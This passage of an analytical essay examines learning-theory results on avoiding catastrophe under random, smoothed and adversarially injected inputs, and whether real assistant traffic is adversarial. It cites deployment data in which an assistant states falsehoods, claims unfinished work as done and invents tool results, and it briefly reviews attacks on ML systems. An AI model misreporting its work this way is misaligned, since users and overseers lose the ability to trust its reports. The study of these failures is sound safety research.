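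The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the assistant handles x as the mentor would. The second is that chance if the assistant instead uses the mentor's answer for x′ on x. The right-hand side is L times the distance between the two inputs. With L = 1, using the answer for a request 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point of risk. In the paper's X-ray example, if it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot.

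The condition allows similar inputs to have different right answers. A mentor may switch from acting to refusing at a cut-off, as long as the wrong choice is nearly harmless close to it. Plaut and colleagues show that the condition follows, with constant 2L, from two more familiar assumptions: the mentor always picks the safest action, and the safety of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose the mentor picks action a for input x and action a′ for input x′. Moving from x to x′ makes a less safe by at most L times the distance. At x′, a′ is at least as safe as a, and moving back to x makes a′ less safe by at most the same amount. At x, a′ is therefore less safe than a by at most 2L times the distance.

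If the right action is certain to be safe and the borrowed one is certain to be fatal, the left-hand side of the formula is 1, so the two inputs must be at least 1/L apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, they must be at opposite ends if L = 1, but can be as close as 0.01 if L = 100. The fatal band violates the condition for every L, because inputs on either side of its edge can be arbitrarily close together.

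Real tasks do seem to have edges of this kind. A command that deletes a folder and one that deletes a whole disk can differ by a single character. Plaut and colleagues reply that distance can be measured under a different encoding of the inputs. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable encoding would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. Their main algorithm works without being given the encoding or L. It only needs a way to obtain the distance between a new input and the nearest relevant one it has queried.

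That requirement is weaker, but the difficulty remains. Choosing a measure of distance that keeps every fatal pair far apart requires already knowing a good deal about what is fatal. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs exist, but Plaut and colleagues leave open whether the standard ones measure distance in a space where local generalization holds.

### Half a million small risks

Local generalization rules out the fatal band, but it does not make random inputs safe for every class of policies. In their main negative result, Plaut and colleagues assume uniform, independent inputs, costs that are the same in every round, local generalization, and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. In the worst case, the assistant's probability of failure still tends to 1 unless it asks the mentor for help at a rate that does not fall to zero.

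This time the difficulty comes from the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues again divide the scale into f sections and choose the right action in each by coin toss, so a query in one section gives no information about the others. A wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section, and its risk rises steadily to L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

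With a million requests, 1,000 queries and L = 1, the choice $f=\sqrt{gT}$ again gives about 31,600 sections. At least 30,600 of them never receive a query, and the assistant is wrong about half the time in those, so it makes about 484,000 errors. Each error has at most about a 1 in 63,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average chance is half that. If the run continued after a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be about 3.8, so the chance of having none is $e^{-3.8}$, or about 2 per cent. The assistant is still an excellent learner by average regret, losing only about four millionths per round.

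There must be too many sections for the assistant to query them all, but few enough that errors still do significant harm. If there were as many sections as rounds, each error would do so little harm that the total would stay near L/8 however long the system ran. With the number Plaut and colleagues use, the total is of order $L\sqrt{T/g}$, which grows without limit whenever the number of queries g is sublinear.

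One objection is that the policy class is unreasonably rich. The coin tosses can produce every combination of answers, so the VC dimension is f, which grows without limit as the horizon does, and a class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable even from i.i.d. inputs. This objection has some force, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the construction must have infinite VC dimension, because they can prove a guarantee for finite VC dimension when the inputs are random or nearly so. But the objection concerns the target rule rather than the inputs. It is also unclear how rich a real supervisor's policy is. A supervisor who applies a single principle is easy to learn from, while one whose decisions depend on thousands of unrelated exceptions is closer to the coin-tossing mentor.

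### Chosen inputs without a catastrophe

A learner with local generalization and a mentor can handle cut-offs even when an adversary chooses the inputs. Without them, the adversary can make any learner wrong half the time. Plaut and colleagues prove the positive result for inputs on a line and any mentor whose policy divides the line into at most K segments, each with a single action. A cut-off has K = 2. The adversary can choose any input at each step, after seeing the assistant's earlier behaviour.

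Their algorithm divides the line into buckets of length 1/g, where g is now a number the designer chooses. It treats each request as follows:

1. If the mentor has not yet answered any request in the bucket, the assistant asks.
2. If the bucket already has an answer, the assistant copies it.
3. Once a bucket has handled T/g requests, the assistant splits it in half. The half that contains the request the mentor answered keeps that answer, and the other half needs a new one.

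The assistant can only go wrong in a bucket that contains the cut-off, because everywhere else the whole bucket has the same right answer. An error there costs at most L times the length of the bucket. The adversary can send request after request to the same place, but after T/g of them the bucket splits, and later errors cost at most half as much. The costs over successive splits are then at most

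$$\frac{T}{g}\cdot\frac{L}{g}\left(1+\frac12+\frac14+\cdots\right)=\frac{2LT}{g^2}.$$

The theorem multiplies this by K, a slight overcount because K segments have only K − 1 boundaries between them. The risk of catastrophe therefore exceeds the mentor's by at most $2LKT/g^2$. The number of queries is at most (D + 4)g, where D is the distance between the largest and smallest inputs.

Plaut and colleagues set $g=T^c$ for some c between 1/2 and 1. With c = 3/4, T = 1,000,000 requests between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a single cut-off, g is about 31,600. The added risk is then at most 0.4 per cent, and the assistant asks at most about 158,000 times. The halving sequence can still cause more than 400,000 errors, but they are all so close to the cut-off that together they do almost no harm.

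A single band has K = 3, so the same algorithm limits the added risk to 0.6 per cent for the rule that was almost certain to be fatal under random inputs. The assistant is much safer even though the inputs are much worse, because narrow bands can no longer contain large amounts of harm.

About 16 per cent of requests still go to the mentor, so the system is far from self-sufficient, and the bound on that share falls so slowly that it reaches 1 per cent only after about 60 billion requests. Choosing c = 0.6 cuts the queries to about 20,000 but raises the bound on the added risk to 25 per cent. That bound is also proportional to L. With L = 100, which allows fatal differences between requests only 0.01 apart, it rises from 0.4 to 40 per cent for the original c.

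The following table compares the cases for a million requests. "Local generalization" means L = 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Inputs | Mentor's policy | Cost of an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cut-off | Fatal | No catastrophe, about 27 queries on average |
| Random | One band | Fatal | At least 83% chance of catastrophe with 1,000 queries |
| Random | Independent choice in each section | Local generalization | About 98% chance of catastrophe with 1,000 queries |
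| Halving sequence | Cut-off | Fatal | Assistant must ask in every round |
| Any sequence | Cut-off | Local generalization | At most 0.4% added risk with at most 158,000 queries |

Adversarial inputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. Catastrophe occurs without an adversary in the second and third rows, and an adversary adds hardly any risk in the last row. The source of the inputs can still matter, since it makes the difference between 27 queries and a million in the first and fourth rows.

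Premise 1 is therefore false as a general claim about proofs that catastrophe is unavoidable. These proofs also don't need anyone to design the supervisor's policy to defeat the AI system. The position of the fatal band is random, and so are the right actions in the coin-tossing example. Someone who objects that the proofs choose the worst target rule instead of the worst inputs would have to argue that real policies have enough structure for a few answers to settle most cases, or that mistakes near a familiar case have minor consequences. Either could be true in a given application, but neither follows from the fact that most users mean no harm.

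### The case that is still open

Given a mentor and local generalization, the bucket algorithm is safe under fully adversarial inputs for some classes with finite VC dimension and infinite Littlestone dimension. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for every class with finite VC dimension.

A rough count suggests why the bucket algorithm does not settle the matter. Suppose each request has two scores, so that inputs lie in a square, and a straight line separates the requests to accept from those to refuse. If the assistant divides the square into k × k cells, the line passes through at least about k of them. Let each cell handle C requests before it splits. An adversary can force errors costing about L/k each in all the cells on the line, for a total of about

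$$k\cdot C\cdot\frac{L}{k}=CL.$$

On a one-dimensional scale, only one cell contains the cut-off, so the total lacks the factor k and can shrink to zero. In the square, the total can't shrink to zero, because C has to grow to keep the number of queries sublinear. A successful algorithm would have to use what the answers in some cells imply about the position of the line in others. It is not obvious whether that is always possible.

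Later work comes close to the question but doesn't answer it. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026), Plaut and colleagues recover their earlier positive result with a more general proof but still rely on the standard assumptions of online learning. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives a regret bound for adversarial sequences that depends on the VC dimension rather than the Littlestone dimension, but it compares the learner with a weaker reference. In the simplest case, some rule in the class must give the right answer everywhere within a fixed distance of each input, much like the gap around the cut-off that limited the assistant to seven mistakes. The paper also defines regret by the number of errors, not the chance of a catastrophe.

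The question therefore seems to be open. If the answer is yes, an adversary who controls the inputs could make safety harder to achieve but not impossible, given finite VC dimension and local generalization. If the answer is no, the objection would hold for some classes of policies, because the assistant would be safe with random inputs but not with chosen ones.

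## Models between random and adversarial inputs

The inputs of a deployed system are probably neither a random sample nor a sequence built to defeat it. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari made this point about learning problems in general in *Online Learning*, and suggested keeping the adversary but restricting its moves. Theorists have since done this in two main ways. Smoothed models limit how precisely the adversary can choose each input. Injection models let it choose its inputs exactly, but assume that the other inputs are random and allow the learner to decline to answer.

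### Blurring the adversary's aim

Smoothed analysis began as a way to explain why some algorithms work much better in practice than in the worst case. The simplex method, which solves optimization problems with linear constraints, takes exponential time on specially constructed inputs but runs fast on the inputs people have. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty point out in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* that following worst-case analysis literally would mean not using the method, contrary to decades of experience. In 2004, Spielman and Teng proposed a model in which an adversary chooses the input and random noise then changes it slightly. An algorithm does well in this model if its bad inputs are so isolated that the noise usually moves the input away from them. The objection that worst-case inputs are the wrong model for deployment risk rests on a similar hope that the inputs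 on which AI systems fail are isolated.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari brought the idea to online learning. In the more general version that theorists now use, the adversary picks a probability distribution in each round, after seeing everything that has happened so far, and nature draws the input from it. There is a fixed distribution μ, called the base measure, and a number σ between 0 and 1 such that, for every set A of inputs and every round t,

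$$p_t(A)\le\frac{\mu(A)}{\sigma}.$$

Here $p_t(A)$ is the chance that the input in round t falls in A, given the past. If σ = 1, the inputs are i.i.d. draws from μ. If σ = 0.1, the adversary can make any kind of input at most ten times as likely as μ does. As σ approaches zero, the restriction disappears. (When Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee for finite VC dimension and nearly random inputs, "nearly random" means smooth in this sense.)

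In the example of the cut-off on danger scores, if the base measure is uniform between 0 and 1, an adversary restricted to σ = 0.1 has to draw each request's score from a distribution that covers at least a tenth of the scale. The halving attack then fails, because the range that could contain the cut-off soon becomes much narrower than that.

If an assistant always guesses the longer part of the range in doubt, each mistake at least halves that range. After 24 mistakes the range is narrower than σ/T, which is one ten-millionth for a million requests. Each later request has at most a (σ/T)/σ = 1/T chance of landing in the range, so the assistant makes at most one further mistake on average. The average total is at most 25, even against an adaptive adversary, whereas the coin-toss sequence of exact midpoints caused 500,000.

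The general upper bound on the average number of mistakes is about $\log_2(T/\sigma)+2$, so it grows slowly as $\sigma$ shrinks. If random noise shifts each score within a window of width $\sigma = 10^{-10}$, the assistant still makes at most 55 mistakes on average.

### Why finite VC dimension is then enough

A general class of rules has no single range in doubt, so the proof is different. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty show that the adversary's inputs can almost always be treated as part of a moderately larger set of random ones. Suppose the adversary draws its input uniformly from some set S that makes up a share σ of all inputs. (Every smooth distribution is a mixture of distributions like this.) If we also draw k inputs uniformly from all inputs, any that land in S are themselves uniform draws from S, so one of them can stand in for the adversary's input. This fails only if all k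 miss S, which has probability $(1-\sigma)^k$.

The same construction works in every round because the uniform draws are independent of the past, even though the adversary's choice of S may depend on it. The whole adversarial sequence is therefore a subset of kT independent uniform draws with probability at least $1-T(1-\sigma)^k$. For σ = 0.1 and a million requests, 175 draws per round bring the chance of failure below 1 per cent.

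The learner can then replace the class by a finite list of representative rules. Each rule in the class disagrees with some representative on at most a share ε of uniform inputs, and a list of $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ rules is long enough. To exploit the difference, the adversary would have to pile up inputs in the thin region where the target rule and its representative disagree. But when the VC dimension is finite, a large random crowd puts few points in any of these regions, and the adversary's inputs are part of the crowd. The learner can run Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each rule on the list and lowers it when the rule errs. In the form given in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, the resulting regret is of order

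$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\log(T/\sigma)}.$$

With a million requests, VC dimension 10 and σ = 0.1, this comes to about 12,700, or 1.3 per cent of requests, ignoring constant factors. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty also prove a nearly matching lower bound.

The bound holds even if the adversary chooses the answers as well as the inputs. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari had found something similar for an adversary who picks the worst answers but must draw its inputs from a fixed distribution, and concluded that the choice of inputs determines how hard the problem is. This supports the objection's focus on where inputs come from.

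It also makes clear how strong premise 2 would have to be. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* shows that a looser cap is still enough for every class of finite VC dimension. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) adds that some cap is also necessary. It considers any family of distributions from which the adversary may choose in each round, and finds that all classes of finite VC dimension are learnable exactly when the family satisfies

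$$p(A)\le\rho(\mu_0(A))$$

for some base measure $\mu_0$ and some function ρ that goes to zero as its argument does. In other words, anything rare under the base measure must stay rare whatever the adversary does.

Even if most users are honest, such a cap need not hold. Suppose 99 per cent of requests are random and an attacker writes the other 1 per cent. The attacker can give a single exact request a 1 per cent chance of arriving, although its probability under the base measure is zero. In a million rounds the attacker gets 10,000 turns. If the assistant has to answer every request, a coin-toss halving sequence spread over those turns causes close to 5,000 mistakes. The random requests narrow the range in doubt a little, but they hardly ever fall in it after the first few dozen midpoints.

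### Whether typed text is ever smooth

The usual reason to assume smoothness is that real-world inputs are noisy. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes smoothness as capturing real-world noise and imprecision. This is plausible for a camera or a pressure sensor, whose readings contain errors that no attacker controls, but less so for a typed prompt, which reaches the system exactly as its author sent it.

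With the earlier vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. If the base measure is uniform over them, an attacker who picks one exact prompt has $\sigma=10^{-5000}$. With the same T and d as before, the regret bound rises from 12,700 to about 340,000. That is about one error in three requests, before constant factors, so the bound is close to useless. The halving algorithm has a stronger guarantee of at most 166,000 mistakes, but only if the target rule is in the class.

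Some randomness in the wording barely lowers the bound. If the attacker chose each of 100 words at random from ten alternatives, the bound would still be about 336,000. If about 32 tokens were equally plausible at each point in an ordinary message, ordinary messages would make up such a small share of all possible strings that the bound would be about 284,000 even for honest users.

Ordinary traffic is a better base measure. σ then measures how much more common the attacker makes any kind of request than usual. If the attacker sends only a kind that normally makes up one request in a million, then $\sigma=10^{-6}$, and the bound is only about 16,600, because σ appears inside a logarithm. This assumes that, within that kind, the attacker's prompts have the same distribution as other people's. A string of odd characters that no ordinary user would send has a base probability close to zero,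 so no useful σ exists.

Benign software can also violate smoothness. A script that resends a long request after a network failure puts all the probability on one prompt. The repetition does no harm because the assistant has already seen the right answer. Smoothness is sufficient for learning from a sequence of inputs, but a sequence without it may still be easy to learn.

### Who fixes the base measure

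The bound of order $\sqrt{Td\log(T/\sigma)}$ assumes the learner knows the base measure. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, object that any particular choice of base measure is often hard to justify. They also give text as an example of data with strong dependence over time. Smoothness allows such dependence as long as no single round is too predictable.

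Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, gave the first algorithm with sublinear regret for a learner that does not know the base measure and may face answers that no rule in the class fits. Voitovych and colleagues achieve this with a simpler method. In each round, their learner adds random noise to its past data and follows the rule that fits best. It doesn't need to know μ, σ or T. Its regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$, where σ is no longer inside a logarithm. For a million requests and VC dimension 10, the two formulas give:

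| σ | Base measure known | Base measure unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 31,600 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 16,600 | no guarantee |
| $10^{-5000}$ | 340,000 | no guarantee |

"No guarantee" means that the formula's value exceeds the number of requests. The figures omit constants and, in the right-hand column, logarithmic factors. A better algorithm could improve the figures by at most a factor of about √d, so there would still be no guarantee against the attack that concentrates on one request in a million.

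The halving sequence shows why a learner can do much worse when it doesn't know the base measure. Take 20 midpoints from the sequence and let the base measure be uniform on those points. Each point has base probability 1/20, so the attack is smooth with σ = 0.05, even though every request is exact. A learner that knew this base measure would know the requests in advance and could infer nearly all the answers from them. The sequence looks like any other halving attack to a learner that doesn't know the base measure. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, prove that a gap between known and unknown base measures also exists for learners that output probabilities instead of decisions.

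A company can estimate ordinary traffic from its logs, but the estimate would have to be accurate for the rare kinds of input that an attacker is likely to use, and the logs contain almost no examples of these.

Limits on computing time increase regret further. The learner that runs Hedge needs a list of rules far too long to store. Haghtalab and colleagues give a practical algorithm that only has to fit a rule to past data once per round, but even with a known base measure its regret is of order $\sqrt{Td\,\sigma^{-1/2}}$. For $\sigma=10^{-6}$ that is about 100,000 instead of 16,600. They also prove that any algorithm running in much less than $\sqrt{d/\sigma}$ time must have regret that grows as a power of $1/\sigma$.

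### Weakening the comparison instead

*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* escapes the worst case without restricting the adversary by comparing the learner with a weaker reference. This reference can be a rule that must be right everywhere near each input, right for clearly more than half of the random perturbations of the input, or right with some margin of confidence. The regret bound also depends on how many small neighbourhoods are needed to cover all possible inputs.

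With a radius of 0.005, 100 neighbourhoods cover the scale of danger scores, and the regret over a million requests is at most about 2,400 for any sequence. This doesn't solve the halving attack, because after about seven midpoints every further request lies within 0.005 of the cut-off, so the reference counts as wrong in every round. The assistant can then be wrong half the time and still have no regret. The bound is useful where errors close to the boundary are harmless, which is much the same condition as local generalization in the mentor model.

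### Ordinary traffic with attacks mixed in

The attacker with 1 per cent of the traffic suggests a different model. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty proposed it in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. At the start, the adversary fixes a distribution μ for ordinary inputs and a target rule. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input. If it does, it can choose any input at all. If it doesn't, nature draws an ordinary input from μ.
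2. The learner sees the input but not where it came from. It predicts an answer or abstains.
3. The learner sees the right answer, which always follows the target rule, even for injected inputs.

Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was ordinary. The adversary can inject any number of inputs, even a majority, but the ordinary ones must be random. The model also permits exact strings, so it avoids the difficulty about typed text.

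Goel and her co-authors have in mind a doctor who declines to diagnose unfamiliar symptoms and a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver in strange weather. Unpenalized abstention is essential, because the adversary could otherwise inject the entire sequence and run the halving attack. The learner only needs to recognize when its own uncertainty is of a kind that ordinary inputs rarely cause. It does not need to identify injected inputs, which is nearly impossible from a single example.

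### When the learner knows what ordinary looks like

Blanchard and colleagues give the best result for a learner that knows μ. For a class of VC dimension d and any β > 0 that the designer chooses, their algorithm guarantees

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{needless abstentions}]\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

The mistake bound holds in every run, against an adaptive adversary, and for any number of injections. With d = 10 and β = T = 1,000,000, the algorithm makes at most about 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions. Goel et al.'s original algorithm had a mistake bound of order $d^2\log T$, so the new bound is smaller by a factor of d.

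In the cut-off example, suppose ordinary danger scores are uniform, and let w be the width of the range in doubt, which is also the chance that an ordinary request falls there. For each request in that range, the algorithm computes what 1 + βw would become under each answer. If both values would be more than three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that gives the larger value.

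The assistant never abstains while the width of the range, w, is at least 1/β. With β = 1,000,000, an adversary who sends midpoints causes about 20 mistakes before the range narrows to about a millionth. The assistant then declines nearly all the remaining midpoints, which is not penalized because they are all injected. On average, ordinary requests land in such a narrow range less than once in a million rounds.

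For a general class, the algorithm replaces 1 + βw with a potential, a single number that measures how much uncertainty remains:

$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V).$$

V is the set of rules not yet ruled out, and $\rho_k(V)$ is the chance that those rules can label k fresh ordinary inputs in every possible way. The potential starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and stays at least 1 as long as the target rule is in V. Each mistake multiplies the potential by at most 3/4, since the learner errs only when the true label is the one that gives the smaller potential. After M mistakes, $1\le(3/4)^M(1+\beta)^d$, which gives the mistake bound.

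The learner abstains only if both answers would leave the potential high. This requires the current input, together with a few fresh ordinary ones, to be unusually likely to form a set that the surviving rules can label in every way. An ordinary input is itself a fresh draw, so on average it adds one input to the set and moves the corresponding term one place along the sum, where the weight is β times larger. The excess therefore averages only about 1/β of the potential, and the learner abstains with probability at most 2/β in each ordinary round.

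The choice of β matters for anyone who wants a limit on grave errors.

| Setting for d = 10 | Mistakes at most | Needless abstentions, on average at most |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1,000,000, β = 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| T = 1,000,000, β = 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| T = 1,000,000,000, β = 1,000,000,000 | 720 | 2 |

If the designer wants needless abstentions to stay at two, the mistake bound grows by 240 each time the horizon grows a thousandfold. If the designer instead fixes β at 1,000, then however long the assistant runs, it makes at most 240 mistakes, but it may needlessly decline up to 0.2 per cent of ordinary requests. A hospital might want this kind of finite bound on mistakes, which holds without any limit on attacks.

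However, 240 mistakes are far too many if a single one can be fatal, and the formula gives a number below one only if the learner is allowed to abstain on everything. The cut-off is an exception, because an assistant can avoid all mistakes by declining the 27 or so ordinary requests in a million that it would otherwise have asked a mentor about.

### When it has to find out

Few operators know the exact distribution of their ordinary traffic, and it is difficult to estimate from a stream that an attacker can pollute. For example, the attacker can send a thousand copies of one request to distort any statistic that averages over past inputs.

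Goel and her co-authors managed without the distribution for two special cases, classes of VC dimension 1 and rules that hold inside a box. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, then covered every class of finite VC dimension, against an oblivious adversary, with a combined error of order $T^{3/4}$ up to logarithms. Blanchard and colleagues have since found the best possible trade-off in that setting. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, their learner makes on the order of $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ needless abstentions. With a million requests and d = 10, leaving constants aside:

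| α | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32 | 316,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3/4 | 31,600 | 316 |

Knowing the distribution would have allowed 480 mistakes and two abstentions.

The new algorithm keeps a similar potential but computes it from the sets of past inputs whose answers the other observations leave open, without trying to estimate probabilities. The proof relies on ordinary inputs being equally likely to have arrived in any order. Only a limited number of them can be of the kind that triggers an abstention, so as more arrive, the latest is less likely to be one. Ordinary inputs don't have to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the adversary could even pick them, provided they arrived in random order. Traffic that drifts over the seasons or follows the news would still violate this random-order assumption.

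No learner can do better by more than a constant factor on every class. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the total number of mistakes and needless abstentions must sometimes reach the order of √T, even for a class of VC dimension 1. An example with a thousand batches of a thousand requests illustrates the argument. Each batch is drawn at random from 1,000 kinds of request, and the assistant should refuse exactly one of those kinds. The next batch is drawn from subdivisions of that kind. When a kind first appears, the assistant cannot tell whether it is the one to refuse.

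If the assistant acts on every new kind of request, it errs in most batches and makes several hundred mistakes overall. If it declines each new kind until it has seen the exception, it declines several hundred requests per batch. Only one batch is ordinary traffic and the rest are injected, but they all look alike, so the assistant can't limit its caution to the injected batches, where declining isn't penalized. It therefore makes either several hundred mistakes or several hundred needless abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues extend the argument to every VC dimension and every point on the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions.

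Attackers who react to what they see are harder to handle. If ordinary requests had arrived in a different order, an adaptive adversary might have injected different inputs, so the argument about random order no longer works. A learner that knows μ avoids this problem because its guarantee already covers adaptive adversaries. For a learner that doesn't know μ, guarantees exist only for classes with extra structure. Rules that compare a weighted sum of p features with a cut-off have that structure, and Blanchard and colleagues prove the same trade-off for them up to a factor of $p^5\log^5T$. With ten features, this factor alone exceeds the number of requests until the system has handled about two trillion. Yu and Blanchard list as an open question whether a comparable guarantee is possible for every class of finite VC dimension.

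### Free abstentions and true labels

In practice, somebody has to deal with the inputs that the assistant declines. Blanchard and colleagues motivate their model with a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and can choose to wait instead. Waiting on an injected input loses no time compared with never guessing at all. But if the assistant passes declined requests to human reviewers, the million midpoints become nearly a million cases for review, and an attacker could use them to overwhelm the reviewers. None of the bounds limits the number of such cases.

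The guarantees also assume that the learner always sees the correct label, even when an attacker chose the input. This is reasonable if a careful expert or an automatic test supplies the labels, but much less so if they come from user ratings, which an attacker can falsify, or from reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. In the algorithm for a known distribution, one false label after a correct prediction can permanently eliminate the target rule, and the mistake bound then no longer holds.

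Little theory exists for this case. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some inaccuracies in the original proofs by Goel and her co-authors, and analyses a learner for cut-offs that receives answers that are sometimes wrong at random. The main difficulty is deciding when to update, because the learner can no longer trust any single answer. The result covers only cut-offs and random errors. An attacker who chooses which answers to falsify would be a stronger opponent than any in these models.

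## Whether ordinary use makes the worst case irrelevant

The smoothed and injection models both assume that an adversary has some influence over the inputs. According to premise 2, most deployed systems hardly have an adversary. The best support for this premise comes from security practice and the logs of widely used assistants.

### The case that most systems are left alone

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that the average organization has little to fear from adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker uses an algorithm to find small changes to an input that make a model err. The standard defence is a robust model, one that an attacker can't easily subvert. Training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs because it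 doesn't rely on correlations that are useful but easy to exploit.

They add that an attacker with full knowledge of a model can usually get the same result more easily by other means. For example, someone able to tamper with a hospital's scans could edit the patient's record instead. Attackers with partial knowledge succeed much less often, at most a third of the time in the experiments they cite.

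In a 2025 conference version of their paper, Raff and colleagues review eight cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organization MITRE. Outsiders got malware past one company's detector by adding strings from its list of harmless files, and others evaded a commercial spam filter by training a copy of it. Academics copied a translation model, defeated face recognition with a printed patch on a hat, and fooled a speaker-verification system with a specially made sound. A face-recognition company left its data and code exposed on the internet. Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results. In the only clear crime, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition and took $77 million.

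For most of these cases, Raff and colleagues recommend either nothing or a remedy outside the model. The tax office could have asked for fingerprints or issued cryptographic keys in person. Other companies can require a credit card, add hand-written rules, retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working, or audit a random sample of decisions. Robust training was one of the few good options for the malware detector, because anyone can buy the product and take it apart. They also exempt governments and their suppliers, financial institutions, and successful companies whose models go into other firms' products. They expect the exemptions to grow, because attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest option left.

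The advice depends on how much worse a successful attack is than an ordinary error. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of an error on an attack relative to the cost of any other error. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. If we ignore training costs, their comparison implies that a robust model is worth having when it loses less accuracy than

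$$z=\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

In Raff and colleagues' example, A is 95 per cent, p is 1 per cent and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, so the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points. With k = 100, it may lose up to 48. The limit is practically the same if only one input in a million is an attack but a successful one does a million times as much harm as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that k can be large, for instance when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. For a catastrophe that nothing can make up for, k has no obvious upper limit, so the rarity of attacks isn't enough reason to dismiss them.

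Another problem is that Raff and colleagues' review leaves out attacks people carried out by hand, such as the campaign in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages. That makes sense for a paper about algorithmic attacks, but anyone can try to talk an assistant out of its restrictions without an algorithm. The review is therefore better evidence about fraud detectors and image classifiers than about assistants that act on written requests.

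### What people send, and what goes wrong anyway

Most requests to assistants look harmless. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that nearly 80 per cent of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, tutoring alone made up about a tenth of all messages.

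Such traffic still produces failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using a language model to grade the responses. These are some of their rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Behaviour | Per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| States as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 322 |
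| Claims to have completed work it has not done | 259 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 247 |
| Misstates or invents the results of tools | 207 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 32 |
| Assists with violent wrongdoing | 16 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 4 |

The most common failures don't require a hostile user. Someone who asks an honest question can get an invented answer. But someone usually has to ask for assistance with violence, and the data don't distinguish malicious requests from those made out of curiosity or for fiction. The sample is also limited to consumer chat, so it excludes business customers, developers who connect their own software, and OpenAI's coding agent.

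*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a subtler kind of harm in 1.5 million interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. About 0.076 per cent had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Few of these cases are likely to be catastrophes, although bad advice to a suicidal person can do irreparable harm. They do show that harm can occur at a steady rate even when nobody intends it.

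Another part of the OpenAI study supports the objection more strongly. Before a release, Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and used its failure rate to forecast the rate after release. In the 13 combinations of content category and release where the real rate changed by at least half, the forecast had the right direction 12 times. Forecasts based on OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right only 7 times. Inputs selected for causing failure were therefore a poor guide to how often failures would occur in ordinary use.

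The traffic was also fairly stable. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the production system accurately. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from users of an older model. Assuming that the old failure rates would continue worked about as well overall as the simulation did. For the common failures of a consumer chatbot, last month's inputs seem to be a good model of next month's, and a much better one than a sequence chosen to do damage.

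### An adversary with no enemy behind it

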